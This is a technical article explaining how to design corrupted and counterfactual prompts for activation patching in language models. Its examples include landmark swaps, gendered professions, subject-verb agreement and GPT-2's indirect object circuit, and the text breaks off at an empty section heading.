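# Designing corrupted and counterfactual prompts for activation patching experiments

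## What a patching experiment compares

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network carry a given piece of information. A researcher runs a language model on two prompts, copies some of the model's internal values from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. The method is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation, and it belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations trained networks perform. The researcher has to design the second prompt, and its wording largely determines what the experiment can find.

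A language model predicts the next token of a text. A token is a word or a piece of one; *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". At each token's position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. The model's layers read this vector and add to it, one layer after another. Each layer has several attention heads. At each position, a head reads only from the residual streams at that position and earlier ones, and adds its result to the stream at that position. The other main part of a layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. An activation is any of these intermediate values. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and predicts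 the token with the highest logit.

### The three runs

The clean prompt in a patching experiment is one on which the model shows the behaviour under study. For example, a competent model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The corrupted prompt changes or destroys the information under study. Here it could be "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark, and the model answers "Paris".

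In the clean run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and the researcher's code saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Louvre prompt and the code records the output. The patched run uses the Louvre prompt again, but the code replaces one activation, such as that of the layer 10 MLP at the last token of the landmark's name, with the one saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered value. If the output shifts towards "Rome", that activation carried information about the landmark that the rest of the network could use. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the same three runs, with the Eiffel Tower as the clean landmark and the Colosseum as the corrupted one. Researchers usually repeat the patch over many layers, heads or positions and record each effect, which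 is called a sweep.

Researchers can also copy activations from the corrupted prompt into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) treats copying clean activations into the corrupted prompt as a test of whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and the reverse as a test of whether the clean activations being replaced are necessary to maintain it.

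To put a number on the effect, researchers often use the logit difference, the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the competing answer. Recovery is the share of the gap between the two unpatched runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the difference "Rome" minus "Paris" is 5 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that brings the difference to 3 has a recovery of (3 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.75. Recovery is 0 if the patch leaves the difference at −3 and 1 if it brings it to 5. The same ratio can be computed from other scores. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, uses the logit of the clean answer alone.

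The ratio can mislead in two ways. If the two prompts barely differ in score, the denominator is small and a trivial change looks like a large recovery. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count characters, therefore keeps only pairs whose clean score is positive and exceeds the corrupted score by more than 0.5. The ratio can also count damage as recovery. If a patch disrupts the computation so badly that "Rome" and "Paris" get equal logits, the difference is 0, and in the invented example the formula gives (0 + 3) / 8 = 0.375, though the patch has carried over nothing about the Colosseum. With unpatched scores of 4 and −4, it would give 0.5, a case Neel Nanda points out in *how to think about activation patching*. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits separately to see whether the right answer's logit rose or the wrong answer's only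 fell.

There are two kinds of corrupted prompt. Token replacement swaps the key tokens for similar ones of equal token length, such as one landmark for another. This produces a counterfactual prompt, which is an ordinary, readable sentence with its own definite answer. Gaussian noise corruption leaves the text unchanged and adds normally distributed noise to the key tokens' embeddings, the vectors that the first layer takes as input.

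### Equal activations have no effect

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* expresses the patched value as the corrupted activation plus the difference (clean − corrupted). If a component has the same activation in both runs, that difference is zero, so the patched run repeats the corrupted run exactly and recovery is 0. A sweep therefore misses any such component, even if the model could not answer either prompt without it.

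The rule can also be used to test the code. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, includes a check that patching nothing reproduces the unpatched probability exactly. Any difference between the two probabilities would mean the code has a bug.

Some of the zeros follow from the architecture alone. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so every activation before the first changed token is identical in the two runs. In the Colosseum and Louvre pair, only "The" comes before that token, but in other pairs most of the sentence does.

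Heimersheim and Nanda give three ways to change the Colosseum prompt, and each one traces something else.

The first is to translate the prompt into Italian, as "Il Colosseo è dentro". The landmark and the fact about it stay the same, so patching between the English and Italian prompts locates where the model stores the language of the text. The model may well use the same machinery for both prompts to recall where the Colosseum stands, in which case the comparison won't reveal that machinery. The score also has to change. Neither prompt favours "Paris", so comparing "Rome" with "Roma" would be more sensible than comparing "Rome" with "Paris".

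Replacing the landmark with the Louvre keeps the language and the type of question fixed. Patching then locates the parts of the model that process the landmark and recall its location, while patching parts that only detect that the text is English has no effect.

The last change leaves the landmark in place and alters the question, from "The Colosseum is in the city of" to "The Colosseum is in the country of". Patching between these prompts locates the part of the model that determines which attribute of the Colosseum to recall. Because the changed word comes after "Colosseum", the activations at the landmark's tokens are the same in both runs at every layer, so a sweep over positions shows exactly zero effect there. A reader who saw only this sweep might conclude that those tokens hardly matter, even though answering either prompt requires knowing which landmark is meant. The Louvre sweep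 could show a large effect at the same tokens.

The same holds for less obvious features of a prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" (answer "Germany") and "Joe Biden is the leader of" (answer "America"). Patching between them finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It will not find components that recognise a political leader or establish that the answer should be a country, because both prompts require those equally.

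This is mostly an advantage. Nanda describes a model as containing many circuits, a lot of which are active on any given input. Some recognise English, some assemble names from several tokens, and some track how common a word is. Using two prompts that differ in only one detail holds nearly all of this constant, so the researcher can study that detail without first understanding the rest. The drawback is that the resulting claim depends on the pair of prompts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual input "defines the task to a large extent", and they fix in advance which counterfactuals belong to each prompt so that competing methods are tested on the same task.

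The converse of the zero-effect rule does not hold, because activations can differ between two runs without the difference affecting the answer. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) made sets of ten arithmetic word problems that were identical except for the last digit of one number, so any later difference in the model's state within a set must come from that digit. At the last token of the prompt, a classifier working on these differences could still identify the digit, with average accuracies of 0.79 to 0.88 in three models and 0.92 to 0.97 in a fourth. Guessing would score 0.10. Even a colour word in an added, irrelevant sentence could be identified from the activations.

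Patching can test whether the model uses such a trace. Merin also gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which never name the country. From layer 12 on, a classifier could identify the country from the state at the last token with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00, but patches of the whole state showed that the model did not use this information there.

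A patch can also have zero effect when the activations differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, lists redundant circuits, where a second route still carries the corrupted information, and clean values that do not fit the corrupted context around them. A zero in a sweep is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant, and no evidence if the component computes the same thing on both prompts.

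### Hypotheses need different predictions

When a patch changes the output, the researcher wants to know what information the patched activation carried. A variable is a piece of information the model may compute or store, such as a name, a position or a partial sum. A patch can show that an activation holds one variable and not another only if the two hypotheses predict different outputs after the patch.

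*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the result at some location, and then adds z. To test this, we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the value at that location with the value from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, rather than 6 or 15, the sums of the two original inputs.

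Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use the same kind of task. In their worked example the base, the input the patched run reads, is (4, 2, 8), and its unpatched answer is 14. The source, which supplies the activation, is (3, 9, 7). If the patched activation holds the partial sum X + Y, the patch brings in 3 + 9 = 12, the network adds the base's own 8, and the output should be 20. If it holds the finished answer, the patch brings in 19 and the output should be 19. The outputs differ, so the experiment can decide. (The paper's figure puts 3 + 9 at 11, and so prints 19 and 18 for these two values.)

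If the source is instead (3, 9, 8), the expected output is 20 whether the network stored the partial sum (12 + 8 = 20) or the finished answer (20). Even if the network produces 20 every time, the result can't show which of the two it stored, because the third number is 8 in both inputs. In general, the two predictions differ by the source's Z minus the base's Z, so the experiment can't distinguish them when those values are equal.

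Distinguishing between other rival hypotheses requires inputs that differ in other ways. Pîslar and colleagues consider seven quantities an activation might hold: any one of the three numbers, the sum of any two, or the sum of all three. The predicted outputs for the base (4, 2, 8) are below, with a third source added for comparison.

| The patched activation holds | Source (3, 9, 7) | Source (3, 9, 8) | Source (5, 4, 4) |
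|---|---|---|---|
| X | 13 | 13 | 15 |
| Y | 21 | 21 | 16 |
| Z | 13 | 14 | 10 |
| X + Y | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| X + Z | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| Y + Z | 20 | 21 | 12 |
| X + Y + Z | 19 | 20 | 13 |

The source (3, 9, 7) distinguishes X + Y from the total, but not from Y + Z. Patching either X + Y or Y + Z would give 20, because X and Z each fall by one between base and source. For the same reason, this source cannot distinguish X alone from Z alone. With (3, 9, 8), patching an activation that holds Z gives 14, the unpatched answer, because Z is the same in both inputs and the zero-effect rule applies. Only the last source gives seven different outputs, none of them 14. In practice, researchers use many pairs instead of searching for one perfect pair, but the pairs have to vary in the right ways. A dataset that always holds Z fixed would have the same ambiguity in every pair.

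No choice of input numbers can separate some rival hypotheses. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers between 1 and 10, and measured at each layer how often the patched output matched each hypothesis. The three single-number hypotheses did well through layer 4, which suggests that the model had not added anything by then. By layer 11, only the hypothesis that the patch carries the total still fitted. However, that hypothesis scored perfectly at every layer, because the patches covered a part of the residual stream that spans all positions, and a patch that carries all three source numbers produces the source's answer as reliably as one that carries their sum. Pîslar and colleagues therefore treat the total hypothesis as trivial, and the single-number patches are needed to distinguish early layers from late ones.

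*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) builds the distinction into its prompts in a more recent experiment on models that output the larger of two numbers. The clean prompt might contain 90 and 60 (invented values), with the answer 90. The corrupted prompt replaces 90 with a number smaller than 60, such as 30, in the same position, so the answer becomes 60. A clean activation is then patched into the corrupted run. The model should answer 90 if the activation carries the value of the larger number, but 30, the wrong answer to the corrupted prompt, if it carries only that number's position. The models gave the smaller number, as expected if the activation carries position. The paper scores its patches by comparing the logit of the smallest number (30) with that of the middle one (60), because a patch that only re-inserts the clean value cannot raise the logit of 30.

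## One-word swaps: gendered professions and verb agreement

The simplest way to make a counterfactual prompt is to replace one word and keep the rest of the sentence. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues did this in an early patching study of language models, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020). They studied GPT-2, a 2019 model family that is tiny by current standards, to find which parts of it raise the probability of "she" relative to "he" after "The nurse said that".

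### From "nurse" to "man"

Vig and colleagues made 2,873 clean prompts by inserting each of 169 professions, all single tokens for GPT-2, into 17 sentence templates. For the corrupted prompts, they replaced the profession with an explicitly gendered word that runs against the stereotype, such as "man" for "nurse" and "woman" for "doctor".

Their score is the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one. In the worked example of the extended version, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), the model gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that" the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of the swap is the proportional change in this ratio:

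$$\text{total effect} = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

The average over all prompts was 112 for GPT-2 small and 225 for the largest version. With random weights, GPT-2 small scored 0.1.

To locate the effect, Vig and colleagues ran the clean prompt again and gave neurons at the profession's position their values from the corrupted run. (A neuron here is one number in a layer's activation vector.) The neurons with the largest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer, and patching about 4% of all neurons had as much effect as patching all of them. Some of this follows from the design, because the two prompts differ at only one position, so replacing the whole embedding there turns one prompt into the other. But the small number of neurons needed is a finding about GPT-2.

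The neurons' role is harder to interpret because "man" doesn't mean "male nurse". The corrupted prompt no longer mentions a profession, and it replaces a word that is female only by stereotype with one that is male by definition. The total effect plus one is the product of two ratios, about 13 for how strongly "man" favours "he" and about 7 for how strongly "nurse" favours "she". Only the second ratio measures bias. A model with no stereotype about nurses would give "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", but it could still favour "he" by 13.1 to 1 after "man". Its total effect would be 12.1, and patching would find neurons that produce it. A positive effect can therefore mean that the patch removed a stereotype, that it introduced the ordinary meaning of "man", or both. The random-weights control can't separate these, since a random network hasn't learned what "man" means either.

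Some evidence suggests that stereotypes contribute. Professions that people rated as more gendered had larger total effects, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 between the ratings and the logarithm of the effect. Within one template, replacing any female-stereotyped profession with "man" gives the same prompt, so differences in effect among those professions come entirely from the clean prompts. The correlation is good evidence that GPT-2's pronoun preferences follow stereotypes, but it doesn't show which neurons are responsible for those preferences.

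Another experiment in the same study kept the professions the same. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer. Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" and patched the attention weights from the pronoun, which determine how much each earlier word contributes to a head's output there. Patching just ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them, and the effect was concentrated in the middle layers. This is a better test of the link between pronoun and profession, though it has its own confound, since a model might assign "she was caring" a higher probability than "he was caring" whoever is in the sentence. The total effect was also far smaller, at 0.25 for GPT-2 small.

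### Which noun to change

Changing a noun's grammatical number is a cleaner swap, because "author" and "authors" name the same profession and the rest of the sentence can stay the same. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) uses this swap to study how models make a verb agree with its subject.

Verb agreement is harder when a second noun separates the subject from the verb, as in "The mother behind the cars approves". The verb has to agree with "mother", but "cars" is closer and may mislead the model. Making each noun singular or plural gives four prompts, which distinguish a model that makes the verb agree with the subject from one that makes it agree with the nearest noun.

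| Noun changed | Prompt | Correct verb | Verb by nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The mother behind the cars | approves | approve |
| Subject | The mothers behind the cars | approve | approve |
| Distractor | The mother behind the car | approves | approves |
| Both | The mothers behind the car | approve | approves |

Finlayson and colleagues changed only the subject. This changes the correct verb, but a model that followed the nearest noun would behave the same on both prompts. Changing only the distractor noun would test how much that noun influences the model. The correct verb would stay the same, and patches at "mother" would have no effect because "mother" comes before the changed word. Changing both nouns mixes the two influences, and the problem is worst when the original nouns are both singular or both plural. If "The mother behind the car" becomes "The mothers behind the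 cars", agreement with the subject and agreement with the nearest noun predict the same change of verb, so patching can't separate them.

The score is again a ratio of probabilities, and the total effect for this sentence works out as

$$\frac{p(\text{approves}\mid\text{mother})}{p(\text{approve}\mid\text{mother})}\times\frac{p(\text{approve}\mid\text{mothers})}{p(\text{approves}\mid\text{mothers})}-1$$

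Here both factors measure agreement, whereas in the profession experiment one of them measured the meaning of "man". If the model makes the right verb 40 times as likely as the wrong one in the singular and 60 times as likely in the plural (invented figures), the total effect is 2,399. For a model that made the verb agree with the nearest noun, it would be 0.

Finlayson and colleagues drew 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. When the verb directly followed its subject, the total effect in GPT-2 was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on model size. Adverbs between the subject and verb, as in "The kids gently admire", raised the effect. A phrase or clause containing another noun in that position lowered it. Two adverbs separate the subject and verb by as much as "behind the cars" does, so the intervening noun mattered more than the distance.

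Patching single neurons gave two patterns across layers. If the verb directly followed the subject, the effects kept growing towards the top of the model. If anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms, one for when the subject and verb are adjacent and one for when they are separated.

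At least part of this contrast arises because the model predicts the verb at the subject's position in one prompt and at a later position in the other. The patches must have been at the subject's position, since they had an effect in the embeddings and the two prompts' embeddings differ only there. In "The athlete", the model also predicts the verb at that position, and the top layer there feeds straight into the output. In "The kids gently", the model predicts the verb one position later, so the subject's number has to reach that position through attention. No attention head comes after the last layer, so patching the subject there must have zero effect, whatever mechanism the model uses. XLNet, which predicts each word at that word's own position, showed the second pattern for every structure, as expected under this explanation. Finlayson and colleagues attribute XLNet's result to its training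 on many word orders.

In GPT-2, the more grammatically similar two structures were, the more of their most influential neurons they shared. This suggests that the separate mechanisms, if they exist, have parts in common.

### Minimal pairs as templates

Linguists test language models on minimal pairs, sentences that differ in a single feature. Usually one is grammatical and the other isn't, as in "The author near the senators is good" and "The author near the senators are good", and the model should assign the first a higher probability. Such a pair is useless for patching because the sentences are identical up to the verb, which the model has to predict.

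*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapts SyntaxGym, a collection of these tests. It keeps only the grammatical sentences, cuts them off before the verb and makes the verb the expected answer. In SyntaxGym, the two grammatical versions of the example differ in both nouns: "The author near the senators is good" and "The authors near the senator are good". CausalGym holds the second noun fixed, so "The author near the senators" should lead to "is" and "The authors near the senators" to "are".

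Each region of a sentence, such as the subject, the preposition or the second noun, becomes a slot in a template. To make a pair, a program puts a singular noun in one sentence's subject slot and a plural noun in the other's, then fills the remaining slots with the same words in both. Mixing words from different test items turned fewer than 50 items per test into 400 training and 100 evaluation examples for each of 29 tasks. The slots also determine which activations to exchange. If a region has more tokens in one sentence than in the other, the patch uses the region's last token in each sentence.

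Because the slots were aligned, Arora and colleagues could follow information through a sentence. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", while the same sentence starting with "The" requires "some". In Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, the effect of the first word moved to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the late layers.

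"No" and "The" differ here in definiteness as well as negation, since "the athlete" picks out a particular person and "no athlete" doesn't. Another CausalGym task contrasts "As the criminal slept" with "As the criminal shot" to test whether the model predicts an object after the verb, but the swap also changes the event described. Some pairs differ in two words even though only one feature changes. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on finding circuits, uses "These students who loved the Borgias" and "This student who loved the Borgias". Both the determiner and the noun mark number, so if a patch at the noun has only a small effect, later layers may still be getting the singular number from the unpatched "this".

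Adding more pairs helps only with differences that vary from pair to pair. The quirks of "author" and "guard" tend to average out, but "No" and "The" are the same two words every time, and the profession swap removes the profession from all 2,873 prompts. Only a different comparison can help with these constant differences, such as replacing "The athlete" with "An athlete", which would change definiteness without adding a negation.

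### Agreement in recent work

The GPT-2 results are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use the agreement swap. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, adapted CausalGym's templates to pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They tightened the design by using only single-token nouns and requiring that the two prompts differ only in the subject's number.

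In the fully trained Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject process its number, the head moves that information to the last position, and eight neurons there help select the verb. Exchanging the circuit's activations between the two prompts produced 83% of the change produced by swapping the subject itself, and exchanging only the head's activations produced 68%. Finlayson and colleagues had found no consistent pattern in GPT-2's attention heads. One likely reason is that they looked at attention weights, as Vig and colleagues did, whereas Yao and colleagues patched the head's output. Changing "key" to "keys" can change the information a head copies from that word without changing how much the head attends to it.

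The same circuit also worked across relative clauses (80% and 89%) and on sentences from Wikipedia (82%). It did slightly worse when the verb directly followed the subject (78%). So this model uses much of the same circuit whether or not other words separate the subject and verb. Early in training, however, two other heads carried grammatical number, although the model's accuracy was already 99%.

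*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) extends the approach to several languages by swapping the subject pronoun and comparing which heads matter in each language. In some pairs, both prompts take the same verb form, as with "I walk" and "you walk" in English. The swap can still shift that form's logit, but these pairs have no logit difference between two correct verb forms to use as a score.

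### Swapping identities

Fairness research still faces the problem of the lost profession, but some recent studies separate what Vig and colleagues had to change together. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models prioritise emergency patients, changes a patient's gender and first name in its main comparison and keeps the symptoms and medical history fixed. It then varies each attribute alone, changing "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male" in one test and Keisha to Aaliyah, a name from the same gender and race group, in another. The audit compares only outputs, but its prompts would also suit patching. However, changing only the gender creates a man called Keisha, and that combination may affect the model because it is rare.

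Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, faced this trade-off with a transformer that reads tables of medical or criminal records. They either flipped only a person's recorded race or also had a language model adjust the features it judged to depend on race. They then used the differences in activations between the original and altered records to build corrections meant to make predictions less sensitive to race. Corrections from the race-only flips usually had larger effects and reduced accuracy more. Anderson and colleagues suspect that some flipped records were unrealistic and that the corrections reflected this as well as race, though the two sets of record pairs also differed in size and filtering.

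*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) is the closest successor to the profession swap. It patches between prompts that give the model different identities, such as "White" and "Black" or "good" and "bad". Most pairs differ only in the identity word, but comparisons with the default prompt also change "assistant" to "student", which brings back a second variable.

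A clean swap is of little use if the model barely responds to it. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) had Mistral-7B predict how demographic groups answer survey questions. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt, such as age and party together, changed the predictions by only about 0.004, while their average error was 0.37. A patch therefore had almost no difference to transfer, so Robbani considers it uninformative that patching one to three heads failed. Patching all 32 heads of one layer, chosen in advance, had a statistically robust effect for only one of six kinds of identity, race combined with political ideology.

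Amplifying a patch can produce an effect that is absent at natural strength, but the result then needs a different interpretation. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), copying a "male" activation into a model writing patient descriptions did not change the patient's gender at natural strength. At twice that strength or more, every patient became male. The activation can evidently control gender, but it remains unclear whether the model normally relies on it when writing these descriptions.

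## Name swaps in the indirect object task

In the agreement prompts, the subject was the obvious word to change. In other tasks, the answer depends on several words, so the researcher has to choose which to replace. The best-studied case is indirect object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) analysed in *Interpretability in the Wild*.

A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". "Mary" is the indirect object (IO), and "John" is the subject (S), whose first and second occurrences are labeled S1 and S2. A simple rule for finding the answer is to take the names in the prompt, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

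### Templates and heads

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a handmade list of common words. Every name, place and object is a single token, so each slot falls at the same position in every prompt from a given template. Each template also has a version with the first two names swapped, so the subject comes first in some prompts ("John and Mary … John") and second in others ("Mary and John … John"). With only one order, a model could get every answer right by always choosing the first name or always choosing the second.

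GPT-2 small does the task well. Across 100,000 prompts, the logit of the indirect object (IO) was on average 3.56 higher than that of the subject. The IO had the higher logit on 99.3% of the prompts, and its mean probability was 49%.

Wang and colleagues attributed most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. A head's name gives its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from 0, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

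| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about S1 to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At S2, attend to S1 and write its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At S2, attend to the token after S1 and write the same position |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, read from S2 and reduce the Name Movers' attention to the subject |
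| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to the IO and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the last token, attend to the IO and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over the copying if the Name Movers stop working |

The three classes of Name Movers write names to the output, and the other four classes only help determine which names they write. This division explains most of the patching results on the task. However, it describes an average over all the templates, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits traced on single prompts cluster by prompt format.

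### Five ways to change the names

Heimersheim and Nanda list five kinds of corruption for a prompt that opens with "John and Mary went to the store" and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". For each example, the table shows the three names in order and what happens to the variables the model might use.

| Names | Right answer | Subject | Place of S1 | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
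| John, Mary, John (clean) | Mary | John | first | |
| **New names, same structure** | | | | Where the model represents names |
| John, Alice, John | Alice | John | first | |
| Alice, Mary, Alice | Mary | Alice | first | |
| Alice, Bob, Alice | Bob | Alice | first | |
| **S2 swap** | | | | Name and position of the IO |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | Mary | second | |
| **Full swap** | | | | Name of the IO, but not its position |
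| Mary, John, Mary | John | Mary | first | |
| **Broken repetition** | | | | Whether a name occurs twice |
| John, Mary, Alice | none | none | none | |
| Alice, Mary, John | none | none | none | |
| **All names changed** | | | | All relevant components |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | none | none | none | |

Putting new names into the same structure keeps the subject in first place and still repeats it. Only the names differ, so patching finds where the model represents them. The choice of which name to replace affects the score. Replacing "Mary" gives "John and Alice … John", which changes the answer to "Alice", so the researcher can compare the logits of "Mary" and "Alice". Replacing "John" gives "Alice and Mary … Alice", where the answer is still "Mary". Both prompts then have the same right answer, as with "I walk" and "you walk", so the researcher can't compare the logits of two right answers.

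The S2 swap changes a single token, from "John" to "Mary". This makes Mary the subject and also makes the subject's first mention the second name in the prompt instead of the first, so patching could pick out both a head that carries the name "John" and a head that carries the position of the subject's first mention. Patching the Previous Token Heads' output at the token after S1 has exactly zero effect, even if the model's answer depends on that output, because all activations before S2 are the same in both runs.

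The full swap exchanges "John" and "Mary" wherever they occur. All three name tokens differ from the clean prompt, but the swap changes fewer variables because the subject still comes first. A head that carries only the subject's position should have almost no effect here. Heimersheim and Nanda label this row as changing the names' positions while keeping the subject and indirect object the same. That description would better fit "Mary and John … John", an order swap that keeps John as the subject but moves his first mention to second place, and so traces position without the name. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses both an order swap and a full swap to test whether a method has isolated the right part of GPT-2 small's activations.

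If S2 becomes "Alice", no name occurs twice, so "John" and "Mary" are equally plausible answers, and patching traces the components that depend on the repetition. Replacing S1 with "Alice" also removes the repetition, but it changes the activations from S1 onwards, so the Previous Token Heads can now have an effect.

Wang and colleagues tested the importance of repetition without patching. They inserted a sentence that repeats the IO, such as "Mary had a good day", after the introduction of the two names and before the part to be completed. Both names then occur twice, so eliminating the repeated name no longer gives an answer. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and GPT-2 small gave the subject a higher logit than the IO in 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the logit difference was 3.64, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause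 the drop.

### Replacing S2, or S1 and the IO

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of tokens matters. They ran GPT-2 small on 500 prompts, copied the clean output of one head at a time into the corrupted run at all positions, and measured how much of the logit difference this recovered. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations away from the mean.

| Corruption | Example | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
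|---|---|---|---|
| S2 becomes the IO | John and Mary … Mary | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| S1 and the IO become random names | Alice and Bob … John | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

The model, task and method are the same, but the two lists of helpful heads have only head 9.9 in common. Swapping S2 mainly finds heads that select a name, while using random names finds only heads that write one.

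In the S2 swap, both names are still in the corrupted prompt. The Name Movers attend to "John", and the model would answer "Mary" if they attended to the other name. The S-Inhibition Heads control this. The clean output of one such head reduces attention to "John", which shifts all the Name Movers towards "Mary" at once. Induction Head 5.5 works a step earlier, by supplying the S-Inhibition Heads with the position of S1. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-Inhibition Heads together, recovery was 1.04, slightly more than the whole gap. (With Gaussian noise on S2 instead of a swap, it was 0.49.)

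With random names, the corrupted prompt no longer contains "Mary", so selecting better among the names in the prompt can't recover it. Patching in the clean output of an S-Inhibition Head would at most steer the Name Movers away from "Alice" and towards "Bob". That wouldn't raise the logit of "Mary", which the score measures. Only the Name Movers can raise it, because their output contains the name "Mary".

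This corruption also removes the repetition, since "John" now occurs only once. The heads that detect repetition must therefore have different activations in the two runs, but none of them appears in the list because the difference cannot affect the score while the right name is missing.

The negative heads appear in both lists because they also handle the name itself. Their clean output lowers the logit of "Mary" under either corruption.

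Neither list is complete. The S2 swap missed Name Movers 9.6 and 10.0, S-Inhibition Head 7.3, Induction Head 6.9 and all the Duplicate Token Heads. The threshold may be part of the reason, because the S-Inhibition Heads each influence several Name Movers, and their large effects increase the standard deviation that a single Name Mover has to exceed. The problem with the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads is that several of them carry the same position, so if a patch restores one, the others still carry the corrupted position. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several choices of tokens where a task allows it.

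### Three unrelated names

Wang and colleagues made the widest change in Heimersheim and Nanda's list by replacing S1, S2 and the IO with three unrelated random names. They called the resulting prompts the ABC distribution. A prompt such as "Alice and Bob … Charlie" keeps the template's grammar but has no repeated name, no single plausible answer and none of the original names.

Wang and colleagues knocked out heads by replacing each head's activation with its average over many of these ABC prompts. Averaging removes what varies between prompts but keeps what they share. In ordinary prompts for the task, one name always occurs twice, so an average over them would still carry the information that a name was repeated. They also averaged within each template separately to preserve the grammar, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

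It is hard to tell from such a wide change what any one head carries. Wang and colleagues addressed this with path patching, in which they changed only what one head passes directly to a chosen target and held the other attention heads at their original values. With ABC prompts as the source and the final output as the target, the heads with large effects were 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, 10.7 and 11.10, the same five that Zhang and Nanda detected by replacing S1 and the IO. Wang and colleagues then made the Name Movers the target, which led them to the S-Inhibition Heads, and continued backwards from there.

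The ABC design also limits the choice of score. Zhang and Nanda found that the probability of the original answer is 0.48 on clean prompts but only 0.0005 on ABC prompts. A patch that restores a Negative Name Mover should lower this probability, but it is already close to zero, so neither negative head shows up. The logit difference has no lower bound, so it does reveal them.

The S2 swap has a milder form of this problem. It leaves the original answer with a probability of 0.03, so no patch can lower the probability by more than that. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as detected. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, so it was not detected.

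The label "ABC" has since become ambiguous. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses it for prompts in which only S2 becomes a random third name, as in "John and Mary … Alice". These prompts remove the repetition but keep both candidate answers. Like the S2 swap, they change nothing before S2, so patching with them cannot show effects at earlier positions. Prompts with three new names can show an effect of the Previous Token Heads at the token after S1.

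### Separating position from name

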